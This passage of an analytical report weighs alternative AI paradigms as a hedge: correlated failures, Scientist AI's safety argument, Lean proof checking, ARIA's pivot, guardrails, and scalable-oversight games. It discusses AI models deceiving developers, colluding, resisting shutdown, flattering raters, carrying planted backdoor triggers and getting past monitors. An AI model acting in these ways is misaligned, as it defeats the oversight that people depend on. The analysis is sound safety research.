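With *f* at 0.1, *q* is 0.9 if the failures are independent, 0.6 if *ρ* is one third and 0.18 if *ρ* is 0.8. In the last case, halving *f* raises *q* only to 0.19, while halving *ρ* raises it to 0.54. When the correlation is high, making the alternative more reliable helps much less than making it more different.

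### Programs written separately can fail together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without talking to each other, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used a two-program variant to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if the programs disagreed. How much reliability this adds depends on how often the versions fail together.

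Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They used 27 programs, nine written by students at the University of Virginia and 18 by students at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked alone from the same specification, which the researchers had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared their answers with those of a 28th program that had already been tested on several million.

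Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 per cent of cases. But more than one program failed on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so that independent failures would have produced. Eight programs failed together on two cases. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one program from Irvine failed on all of the same cases. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together.

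About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, some programmers tested whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle they formed, but forgot that the points are in line at 180 degrees as well as at zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

The extra programs still improved reliability. The published counts imply that when one program failed, another chosen at random also failed about 2 per cent of the time. That is some 26 times the average failure rate of 0.07 per cent, but the other program was still right about 98 per cent of the time. Majority voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate roughly 17-fold, whereas independent failures would have reduced it about 600-fold. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes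 that later work by Hatton also found useful gains from several versions, even without independence.

Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, blamed the result on student programmers, a casual development process and too little testing. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than the critics' programs in every case where the critics had published failure rates. They added that different faults can cause failures on the same input. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, which one of the critics had worked on, had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for the one small problem they tested, and nobody in the dispute produced data showing that it held elsewhere.

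All 27 students used the same programming language and the same specification, so the experiment resembles several companies training similar language models more than it resembles a change of paradigm. A new paradigm should remove some of the shared causes of failure, but it can't remove those that lie in the problem itself. Any AI that has to recognise harm must cope with a vague idea of harm and with situations nobody has seen before, however its developers trained it.

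### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

To their knowledge, Dung and Mai were the first to study which failure modes AI safety techniques share. In October 2025 they compared seven techniques. Two of them were reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Scientist AI. The other five work as follows:

- **AI feedback:** an AI rates a model's answers against written principles, in place of human raters.
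- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model learns more than the supervisor could teach it directly.
- **Debate:** two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the activity inside a network that goes with a concept such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken it.
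- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, and developers train the next AI on the combined result.

Their failure modes include the safety tax and capability that grows very high or jumps suddenly. A model might learn early in training to fake good behaviour, or several AIs might collude. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. Checking an answer may also be no easier than producing it, and a model may generalise its safety training to new situations in a dangerous way.

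In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai think the condition could defeat the technique.

| Technique | Safety tax | Extreme capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard checking | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
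| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have five failure modes in common, so a developer who uses all three has much less protection than three techniques that failed independently would give. Scientist AI avoids four of those five. The table marks the fifth, extreme capability, as unclear, but in their text Dung and Mai count it as a failure mode for Scientist AI because goal-seeking might emerge in any sufficiently capable system.

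On this analysis, Scientist AI complements current methods almost ideally, but a developer might get much of the same variety within the current paradigm. Debate and representation engineering share only one "yes", bad generalisation. Dung and Mai think the two could prevent almost all the failure modes if developers can combine them, but nobody has shown that they can.

The table records two researchers' judgements, and they call their analysis highly exploratory. A "yes" doesn't show how likely the condition is, and a condition missing from the list could make all seven techniques fail. The researchers also contradict the table on iterated amplification when they write that the AIs working on separate subtasks might deceive or collude.

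A more serious problem for a hedge is that several of Scientist AI's favourable ratings depend on the assumption that it has no goals. Dung and Mai clear it of deception because a system without goals has no reason to deceive, and of bad generalisation because it doesn't need safety training. If it turned out to have goals, both failure modes would return together. They clear it of emergent misalignment mainly because they see no particular reason why the effect would carry over to such a different kind of training.

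### Where a failure comes from

Some failures come from the training method. A model trained to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and a model rewarded for pleasing its raters may learn to flatter them. Emergent misalignment seems to work through "evil" characters that the model learned about in pretraining. A paradigm that doesn't train on imitation or rater approval has a good chance of avoiding these failures.

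Other failures come from having goals. Almost any agent does better at its task if it stays switched on, whether it learned from text, video or trial and error. A system built on LeCun's plan would use its world model to pursue objectives, so it might resist shutdown even if it never flattered anyone.

Other failures start with people. If officials define harm badly, the mistake can end up in a formal specification, a neurosymbolic system's rules and a language model's reward. Dung and Mai point out that every technique depends on humans who write code and on machines that can break. Changing the paradigm also doesn't stop anyone from deliberately using an AI to do damage.

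Of the four candidates, only Scientist AI tries to remove the goals. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning what a system can do in the world. They want to increase intelligence and limit the other two. How much *q* could improve depends largely on whether that is possible at high levels of intelligence.

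### The safety argument for Scientist AI

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case that a different paradigm would fail differently. Their predictor is meant to estimate the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from broad assumptions and updating on a fixed set of data. They argue that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with a hidden harmful aim.

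Bengio and colleagues' main condition is that training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its predictions. Suppose a predictor forecasts that a bank will fail, and the bank fails because customers read the forecast and withdraw their money. If the developer rewarded forecasts that came true after publication, the predictor could learn to cause the events it forecast. Under the condition, the predictor may estimate how its own forecast would affect the bank, but developers may not use the outcome to adjust it or choose between saved versions by how well each did after release. They can still add the outcome to the data for a later training run, as one more observation.

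This would restrict a company a good deal. Keeping the version users liked best would break the rule, because the choice would depend on how the answers affected people.

Bengio and colleagues then give an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

All the predictors that a random starting point could give can be grouped by how far they are from the target. *R* is the share of dangerous predictors in the group where that share is largest, and *C* is the most that training can multiply the share within a group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. If *C* were a billion instead, the limit would be 1, which rules nothing out.

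They expect *R* to be tiny because a serious catastrophe would take many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan works only if the predictor underestimates the danger on 30 separate questions, and a predictor with random errors does so half the time on each. If the errors are independent, it underestimates the danger on all 30 about once in a billion times. But a neural network uses the same adjustable numbers to answer every question, so one fault might affect many answers. If the common cause is strong enough, the chance could be closer to one half. The argument that *R* is tiny therefore has the same problem as the argument for ten independent protections.

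Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because training gives no reward for causing harm, so any tendency towards dangerous predictors would be accidental. They formalise this by requiring training to treat equally likely futures alike. In one of their examples, a number drifts left or right at random, and the predictor's forecasts influence each step. A predictor that meets the requirement can't pull the number towards a point on the right without pulling equally towards the matching point on the left. It could still pull the number towards the middle, so the protection has gaps. They also acknowledge that the requirement is hard to test from a system's outward behaviour.

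The argument also requires that every item in the data carry Scientist AI's label of fact or claim, and that nobody chose the data to steer the result. Bengio and colleagues state what the labeling has to achieve but don't provide a finished method for it. The argument leaves out misuse, honest mistakes, trick questions, groups of predictors that interact, and agents that use the predictor as a component.

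### Objections to the argument

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of an earlier harm bound from Bengio's group, challenges the assumption that the correct theory of the world is among those the system can consider. It argues that checking this would mean checking that the system's picture of the world is adequate, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to provide. The 2026 paper makes the same assumption. Bengio and colleagues defend it by arguing that ordinary language, mathematics and computer code can express every known scientific model. But a system that can express the right theory may still fail to find it.

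They also measure safety against what the data support, not against the truth. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, even a perfectly honest predictor will miss it, and a frontier model trained on the same raw data could easily miss it too.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a critique of the 2025 proposal, objects that training on human text again produces a model that can play a malicious character. The labels are meant to prevent this by having the predictor learn that a person made a threat, rather than learn to make threats. They work only if the predictor keeps this distinction in subjects where nearly all the data are things people said, which Bengio and colleagues treat as an assumption to test by experiment. The critique also questions whether a system can learn cause and effect without acting on the world, though records of past experiments would supply some of this knowledge.

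The network might also contain information that it never puts into words. Bengio and colleagues require it to explain its predictions through written statements, each with a probability, and training penalises inconsistent statements. They accept that some beliefs could stay hidden, but argue that a hidden aim would do serious harm only through a long series of coordinated wrong answers. That argument again depends on whether *R* and *C* are really small.

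*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* also notes that training can't stop anyone from connecting the finished predictor to software that acts on its answers. The whole system might then have goals even if the predictor has none. LawZero plans to build agents this way, with safeguards, but the 2026 argument doesn't cover those agents.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the result as showing no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The paper itself makes a more limited claim, in which competitive accuracy depends on separate assumptions about language and engineering. The result gives a funder a plausible reason to expect a higher *q* for one kind of loss, in which the AI develops harmful aims of its own.

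### What a weak system's clean record is worth

Trailing paradigms are also harder to test for safety, because some failures require a capable system. A model can't deceive its developers for long unless it can work out what they are checking, and it can't exploit a flaw in a guardrail unless it can find the flaw. A weak system will pass tests for these failures whether or not its paradigm is safe.

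Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a paradigm would be dangerous at full scale. Let *d* be the chance that tests on a small system would reveal the danger if it exists. After a clean result, the chance that the paradigm is dangerous falls to (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*). That is 9 per cent if *d* is 0.9, but still 49 per cent if *d* is 0.05 because the small system could hardly fail in the relevant way.

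The current paradigm once had a similarly clean record. GPT-4 could manage only short tasks, so it couldn't have carried out anything like the Hugging Face break-in, and its behaviour gave little sign of what its successors would do. Comparing today's Scientist AI prototypes with today's frontier agents would therefore unfairly favour the prototypes, because they can't yet do most of the things that cause problems with agents.

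Testing has limits even when the system stays the same. A million trials without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that tests can't establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs, and that experiments can't show, at that level of reliability, that separately written versions fail independently. For a trailing paradigm, the tests are also run on a different system from the one people would eventually rely on.

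A bad record in a small system is much more informative than a good one. If a small Scientist AI started to slant its answers to influence people, that would be strong evidence against the claim that its training removes such motives. Small systems are therefore better for trying to refute a paradigm's safety case than for confirming it.

### Evidence that could bridge the gap

Researchers can remove the difference in capability by comparing systems of equal size. LawZero plans such comparisons with ordinary models to measure the safety tax, and they could serve this purpose too. Bengio and colleagues argue that a Scientist AI could in principle recover an ordinary language model's predictions, so the two could take the same tests. They would not build the real system from an existing language model, but they think retraining one could give evidence about safety as well as capability.

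Such a comparison should record which cases each system fails, as well as how many. Suppose each fails 100 of 1,000 cases. If their failures were independent, both would fail about 10 of the same cases. If they both fail 60 of the same cases, the alternative works in only 40 per cent of the cases where the ordinary model fails, and *q* on that test is 0.4. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tests twelve language models for correlated failures by having them write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. A similar study could include a model from another paradigm. The cases would have to involve dangerous behaviour, because two systems that both get hard sums wrong may still differ in whether they deceive people.

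Repeating the comparison at several model sizes would show whether the overlap grows. This works best for behaviour that is already common enough to measure in small models. Bengio and colleagues propose asking a predictor both whether a claim is true and whether people would say it, then checking that the answers differ where they should and stay the same after translation or rewording. If errors on this test fell steadily over a thousandfold increase in computing, a funder would have some reason to expect them to keep falling. If a test finds no deception at any size, there is no trend to extend, and deception could still appear suddenly in a larger model.

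Researchers can also raise *d* by planting a fault. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues, who gave language models a hidden trigger for bad behaviour and found that standard safety training could fail to remove it. Researchers could plant a similar trigger in a small Scientist AI and see whether its training removes the trigger. This would give the tests a failure to find even if the system was too weak to develop one by itself.

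A proof can apply at any scale where its conditions hold. An inspector could check the training code of a Scientist AI of any size for steps that reward the consequences of its answers. But an inspector could not read off *C* and *R* directly, and measurements on small systems might not hold for large ones.

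## Checking what frontier systems produce

A trailing system can help control a much stronger one if it only has to check the stronger system's work, and if checking that work takes much less skill than producing it. The difference in skill is very large for mathematical proofs. It is smaller for judging whether an agent's plan would hurt somebody, and it may disappear if the agent works against the checker.

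### Why checking can be easier

A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in a fraction of a second, but finding the primes from their product may take longer than anyone can wait. Once someone finds them, everyone else can quickly check the answer by multiplying them.

A proof can be easier to check than to find. Suppose a mathematician has 10 plausible moves at each step and the proof takes 20 steps. There are then 10^20 possible sequences of moves, but a checker only has to go through the 20 steps in the finished proof. Good mathematicians have the judgement to avoid most of the dead ends, but a checker doesn't need that judgement.

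Engineers use the same difference when they ask for a certificate, a mathematical object that shows a system has some property. ARIA, the British research agency behind *Safeguarded AI*, gives the example of Lyapunov functions, which work rather like a measure of energy. If the function's value falls at every step until the system reaches its target, the system must settle down. Suppose a controller halves a power grid's deviation *x* from its target frequency every second, and let *V* = *x*². A second later *V* is *x*²/4, which is smaller for every *x* except zero, so the deviation dies away. For a real grid run by a neural network, nobody may be able to write such a function by hand, so engineers train another network to propose one, and checking the proposal still takes far less work than finding it.

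Other work is harder to check. A claim that a program has no security flaws covers every input a user could give it, and a reviewer may need as much skill as the person who wrote the code. A certificate helps because the producer has to do the extra work of putting the evidence into a form that a simple program can check.

### A proof assistant, step by step

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people and AI systems write mathematics that a computer can check. A very simple theorem, that the sum of two even numbers is even, would go through it like this:

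1. Somebody writes the theorem in Lean's language, along with any definitions it needs. Here, a whole number *n* is even if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = 2*k*.
2. A frontier model writes a proof. It takes *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m*, and claims that *a* + *b* = 2(*k* + *m*).
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, because models and people usually write in shortcuts.
4. Lean's kernel, a small program with fixed rules, checks that each step follows from the definitions, the accepted axioms or earlier steps.
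5. If a step fails, Lean reports an error and the model can try again.

If the model had written 2(*k* × *m*) in the second step, the kernel would have rejected the proof, however persuasive the model's explanation was. A model can also leave a gap by writing "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder but marks as unproved.

A proof assistant's kernel needs more time to check a longer proof, but it doesn't need to be more sophisticated. Frontier models could therefore become much better at mathematics without anyone having to improve the kernel. The kernel could contain a bug, but it is small enough for experts to examine closely, and thousands of proofs depend on the same few rules.

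### OpenAI's mathematics releases

In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files had a "sorry" count of zero, which means they contained no unproved steps. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, AI produced the mathematical arguments, and the company helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean versions.

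The next release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. An unreleased model had produced them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. On average, each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version.

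OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The cause was a sign error in one proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, and OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. Two other manuscripts relied on the faulty construction. Human readers can easily miss a sign error, but Lean's kernel would have rejected any step that depended on it.

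Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the half or more that have no Lean version. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the machine-checked results first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

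People can't keep up with this volume by reading. At an illustrative rate of one manuscript a week, a specialist would need almost 14 years to get through the remaining 719. A panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted wants AI companies to supply formal proofs wherever possible, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026).

Writing the Lean version takes extra work, because somebody has to turn an argument meant for human readers into one with no gaps. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model spent 88 hours on the mathematics of the Navier–Stokes solution OpenAI announced in September, and that formalising and verifying the result took another 17. A system that trails by years probably couldn't translate research mathematics into Lean, but it doesn't have to as long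 as people insist that the frontier model supply the translation.

### What a proof leaves unchecked

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement matches what people meant. For example, Lean will accept a proof that 3 − 5 = 0, because its subtraction for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on stops at zero. The convention is sensible and experienced users know about it, but someone who forgets it may prove a theorem that looks like the one they wanted and means something else.

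Such mistakes are common enough that projects plan for them. The Reservoir page for *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of unsolved problems written in Lean, includes a request for contributors to report and fix incorrect formal versions. A better AI prover makes these errors more serious, because it may find an easy proof of a badly written statement without solving the real problem.

A correct proof can also be of little use. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field and thought only seven were relevant. One of those seven had a Lean proof.

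Outside mathematics, the hardest part is stating what to prove. A network engineer can write an exact firewall rule, such as one that lets only messages from an approved list of addresses reach the pumps at a waterworks. A proof can then show that the firewall applies the rule correctly to every possible message. But the rule doesn't block messages from an approved address whose owner has lost control of it, unless the engineer thought to include that case.

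It is much harder to write a formula for whether an agent's advice would harm a patient or whether a trading plan would destabilise a bank. People disagree about what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable, and a better mathematical language could not settle those disagreements because they aren't mistakes. ARIA accepts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. It funds work on tools for examining specifications and on how the people affected could agree on them.

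Proof checking therefore gives people very strong protection against a frontier model that presents false reasoning as true, but little against one that does exactly what a bad specification allows.

### Why ARIA changed direction

In 2024, ARIA planned to go well beyond checking proofs with *Safeguarded AI*. It was going to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would let another AI control something like an electricity grid only if there was a proof that its plan met a safety specification. Experts would write a mathematical model of the grid with help from AI, and a powerful, isolated AI would then produce both the plan and the proof. ARIA hoped that a few successes would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

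ARIA meant to give the machine-learning part to a single nonprofit, and advertised an £18 million award for it in April 2025. The winner would have developed AI to help build the mathematical models, reason consistently about them, verify that an action was safe and train the agent that would do the work. When verification failed, the agent would have used a backup policy that was less effective but safe in more situations. ARIA wanted to disprove the claim that AI with such guarantees could never compete economically, even if people managed to specify safety.

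ARIA expected the winning applicant to fine-tune a mainstream frontier model in several ways, one for each part of the job, rather than invent a rival to the large language model.

ARIA cancelled the award before choosing a winner. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, gave his reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025). Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements had exceeded expectations too. He now thought that many of the abilities the award was meant to fund would soon "come online" without it, so a separate team was worth much less. When he told colleagues that ARIA would probably end up funding none of the applicants, the agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and its chief executive agreed.

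The money went to the programme's tools instead. ARIA set out the new aim in May 2026, when Nora Ammann was by then running the programme. The aim is to build an open-source toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents write software and mathematical models with proofs attached, and lets people examine what the proofs assume. ARIA also gave a political reason for the change, saying that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society harder to damage.

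Its first tests are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall for connections across the open internet. Many power grids, water systems and air traffic control systems now depend on these connections instead of the dedicated wires they once used. HACMS, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA, is a good precedent. Its verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood long attacks by professional testers on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter. But the human effort needed for such proofs has grown quickly with the size of the system, and ARIA expects AI to help with this. In its current funding call, ARIA asks teams to build security software in eight-week cycles, with machine-checked proofs of the most important properties, while a separate team tries to break it.

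The cancelled work would itself have run on frontier models, so this is not a case of a safer paradigm losing to the frontier. It shows only that an ability developed with public money may be worth very little by the time it is ready if frontier models were about to acquire it anyway. That is a danger for a trailing paradigm whose main product is a skill, such as writing proofs or modelling a supply chain.

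Dalrymple pointed out that better frontier models would make ARIA's tools more valuable, because the models would produce more proofs for the tools to check. He also thought companies could use the tools to train models. A proof has to cover every case, so a model can't earn its reward with code that passes a few tests but fails elsewhere.

The decision also rested on a forecast that later events only partly support. OpenAI's machine-checked results show that general models did become very good at formal proof within a year. They are much weaker evidence on whether such systems can write an accurate model of a hospital or a grid, which was another large part of the cancelled work.

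The new plan hedges against less than the old one would have. If a frontier model that helps with the toolkit has harmful aims, the kernel still stops it from passing off a false proof, but people have to watch its contributions to the specification. ARIA says the amount of help it can take from AI depends on how reliable and well aligned the models remain. A verified firewall also protects only the connection it guards. In the risk formula, it would have a high *r* because it needs little capability, and a low *m* because it would avert only a small part of the possible damage.

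### How Scientist AI would work as a guardrail

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose is meant for cases that formal proof can't reach. It would assess harm in ordinary language and give a probability instead of a proof. It would first identify the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, then estimate the chance that the agent's proposed action would violate at least one of them. If that chance were above a threshold, it would block the action.

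Suppose an agent that manages a company's files proposes deleting old accounts, and the rule forbids destroying records that people need. If the rule covers only current employees, the deletion has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking it. If it also covers former employees who may claim a pension, the chance is 30 per cent. The chance of breaking the rule on at least one of these readings is therefore at least 30 per cent, so the guardrail would block the deletion under any threshold below that. The company could then pass the decision to a person or use a simpler AI that stays within narrower limits.

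Bengio and colleagues let the threshold depend on people's tolerance for risk. One simple rule is to block an action when its expected damage exceeds its benefit. If the action is worth *B* and the harm would cost *H*, the threshold is *B*/*H*. An action worth £100 that could do £1 million of damage would be blocked if the chance of harm is above one in 10,000.

Such thresholds work only if the predictor can estimate small risks accurately. A predictor that can't distinguish a risk of one in 10,000 from one in 100 has to block many harmless actions or let some dangerous ones through. For common accidents, engineers could compare its estimates with tens of thousands of past cases, but there are no such records for global catastrophes. Small risks also add up. An agent that takes 1,000 independent actions a day, each with a one in 10,000 risk of serious harm, has almost a 10 per cent chance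 of causing such harm every day. The guardrail would have to limit the total risk as well as the risk of each action.

The guardrail cannot reliably estimate the probability of harm in a situation that is impossible or extremely unlikely. To calculate it, you divide the probability that both the situation and the harm occur by the probability of the situation. If the situation is impossible, this means dividing by zero. If its probability is one in a million, an error of one in a million in the numerator could move the answer from 0 to 1. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the guardrail reject actions that depend on extremely unlikely premises, especially where harm is possible.

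They expect to start with existing language models, fine-tuned to explain their estimates, and later replace them with a Scientist AI trained from scratch. The early version should be quicker to build, but it would be a weaker hedge because it would share much of its training with the agents it monitors.

### Whether a guardrail must be as smart as the agent

In 2025 Bengio said a guardrail had to be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. If that is right, a paradigm that trails the frontier can't provide a guardrail for frontier agents. But in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that a predictor without goals could be useful "fairly early on".

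He may not have changed his mind as much as this suggests. In June 2025 he also said that guardrails "just need to predict" whether an agent's action is dangerous (Booth, 2025, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy*). He made the stricter statement while explaining why LawZero would need enough money to train at the scale of frontier models, and the later one while arguing that companies could start using the method soon. Neither statement was based on measurements of a working guardrail.

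The two positions are compatible if "as smart" means as good at the guardrail's job, not as capable in general. A pharmacist who checks prescriptions has to know at least as much as the doctor about which drugs are dangerous together, but doesn't have to diagnose the patient's illness. Similarly, a guardrail might be much worse than the agent at writing software and still match it at predicting harm. This becomes less plausible as the agent's plans get more original, because predicting the effects of a plan requires understanding it.

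Bengio told 80,000 Hours that companies now use two kinds of monitor, and he sees problems with both. A small network trained to recognise particular harms needs little compute, but a smarter agent could defeat it. A full-size language model is harder to defeat, but it roughly doubles the compute needed, and nobody can be sure it is honest. A Scientist AI as capable as the agent would also roughly double the compute. A smaller one would need less, but it would share some of the small network's vulnerability to smarter agents.

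He described the first guardrail as one that would reduce the risk "to some extent" and gain time for something better. That is a much weaker claim than safety against a hostile superintelligence, and a trailing system could plausibly meet it. Many of an agent's harmful actions may be careless, such as deleting the wrong files, and the agent doesn't try to hide them. For an agent that does try to get past the guardrail, it is safer to plan with his 2025 standard.

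### How often weaker overseers succeed

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of a capability gap is *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark. It treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system. It covers four games and uses chess-style Elo ratings for both general capability and skill at each game. In Debate, one side argues for a wrong answer in front of a judge. In Backdoor Code, one side hides a flaw in a program and the other looks for it. The other two are Mafia, in which some players conceal which team they are on, and a war game.

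They then used the results to estimate how well a chain of overseers would work. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the strongest. With a gap of 400 points between the first overseer and the final system, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7 per cent |
| Mafia | 13.5 per cent |
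| Backdoor Code | 10.0 per cent |
| War game | 9.4 per cent |

The success rates fell further when the final system was even stronger. Even in Debate, oversight failed almost half the time, and in the other games it failed more than 85 per cent of the time. A company could not rely on oversight with any of these success rates to prevent a catastrophe, though catching one bad plan in ten would still give it some warning.

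A calculation with the Elo formula shows why the kind of task matters so much. Suppose the overseer gains a fixed number of rating points at every link in the chain because checking is easier than producing. Suppose also that the total gap is 400 points and that oversight has to succeed at every link.

| Links in the chain | No advantage | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
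| 1 | 9 per cent | 50 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 2 | 6 per cent | 58 per cent | 94 per cent |
| 4 | 2 per cent | 52 per cent | 93 per cent |

Without an advantage, a chain does worse than a single overseer, because each extra link adds a chance to fail. With a large advantage, even a single weak overseer usually succeeds, and a chain improves the odds only slightly. A proof checker is the extreme case, with an advantage so large that the gap hardly matters. These advantages are invented, but they suggest that people who want to use weak overseers should put more effort into making the work easier to check than into adding links.

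A chain also weakens the case for a different paradigm. If the first link were a trailing Scientist AI and the later links were ordinary language models, a failure common to language models could break all the later links.

The four games are harder than much of what a guardrail does, since they set the overseer against an opponent that is trying to win. A real guardrail can refuse an action when it is unsure, and the company can restrict what the agent can do. But the experiments used language models from early 2025, and an agent in real use may have far more time and information than a player in a short game.

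The overseers were also language models, so the experiments measured how much being weaker hurt oversight but couldn't show any benefit from using an overseer built differently. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, said that Anthropic had chosen to have its Mythos model monitor other copies of Mythos because it was smarter than the alternatives. He thought a much less intelligent judge could still help if its developers had built it very differently, and Bengio agreed.

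Suppose a frontier monitor catches 900 of 1,000 harmful actions, and a weaker monitor from another paradigm catches 400. If the weaker monitor is equally likely to catch any harmful action, it catches 40 of the 100 that the frontier monitor missed, leaving 60 undetected. If its 400 are all obvious cases that the frontier monitor also caught, it adds nothing. A company choosing a second monitor should therefore look at how many of the first monitor's misses each candidate catches, even if the candidate's overall score is poor.

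## Standing in for frontier systems when they fail or are withdrawn

When a hospital's AI system fails, or a regulator orders it off the market, the hospital needs a simpler fallback until the main system returns. The fallback doesn't have to be as good as the original, and engineers often make it much less capable on purpose because a simpler system is easier to trust.

### The Simplex architecture

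Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes a design of this kind, called Simplex, which switches between a high-performance controller and a simpler, trusted one. According to Crenshaw (2008), the combined system keeps the trusted controller's safety and gains the high-performance controller's features.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with programs that sort a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly, but they can't verify a faster one. They run the two in separate virtual machines and let the fast program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any. A small verified program then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program gets the order wrong or takes too long, the system uses the slow program's answer. The final list is therefore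 always correct, no matter how the fast program sorts.

A machine that moves is harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a command is the best one. Sha's solution is to ask only whether the trusted controller could still recover after the command. Take a self-driving car heading towards a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 5 metres per second every second:

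1. The high-performance controller proposes a command, such as holding the same speed for another tenth of a second.
2. A monitor calculates where the car would be afterwards.
3. The monitor compares the distance left with the distance the car needs to stop, which is 20² / (2 × 5), or 40 metres.
4. If at least 40 metres would be left, the car carries out the command. Otherwise the trusted controller takes over and brakes.

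The car needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 45 metres from the wall, the main controller's command would leave 43, so the car carries on. If it is 41 metres away, the command would leave only 39, so the trusted controller brakes and the car stops a metre from the wall. The trusted controller can't park, overtake or plan a route, but its job has a fixed threshold, so engineers can keep improving the main controller without changing the trusted one.

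Sha's real example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex and performs well in many conditions. A second controller uses rules that Boeing developed for the 747 and that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within conditions in which the older rules can fly it stably.

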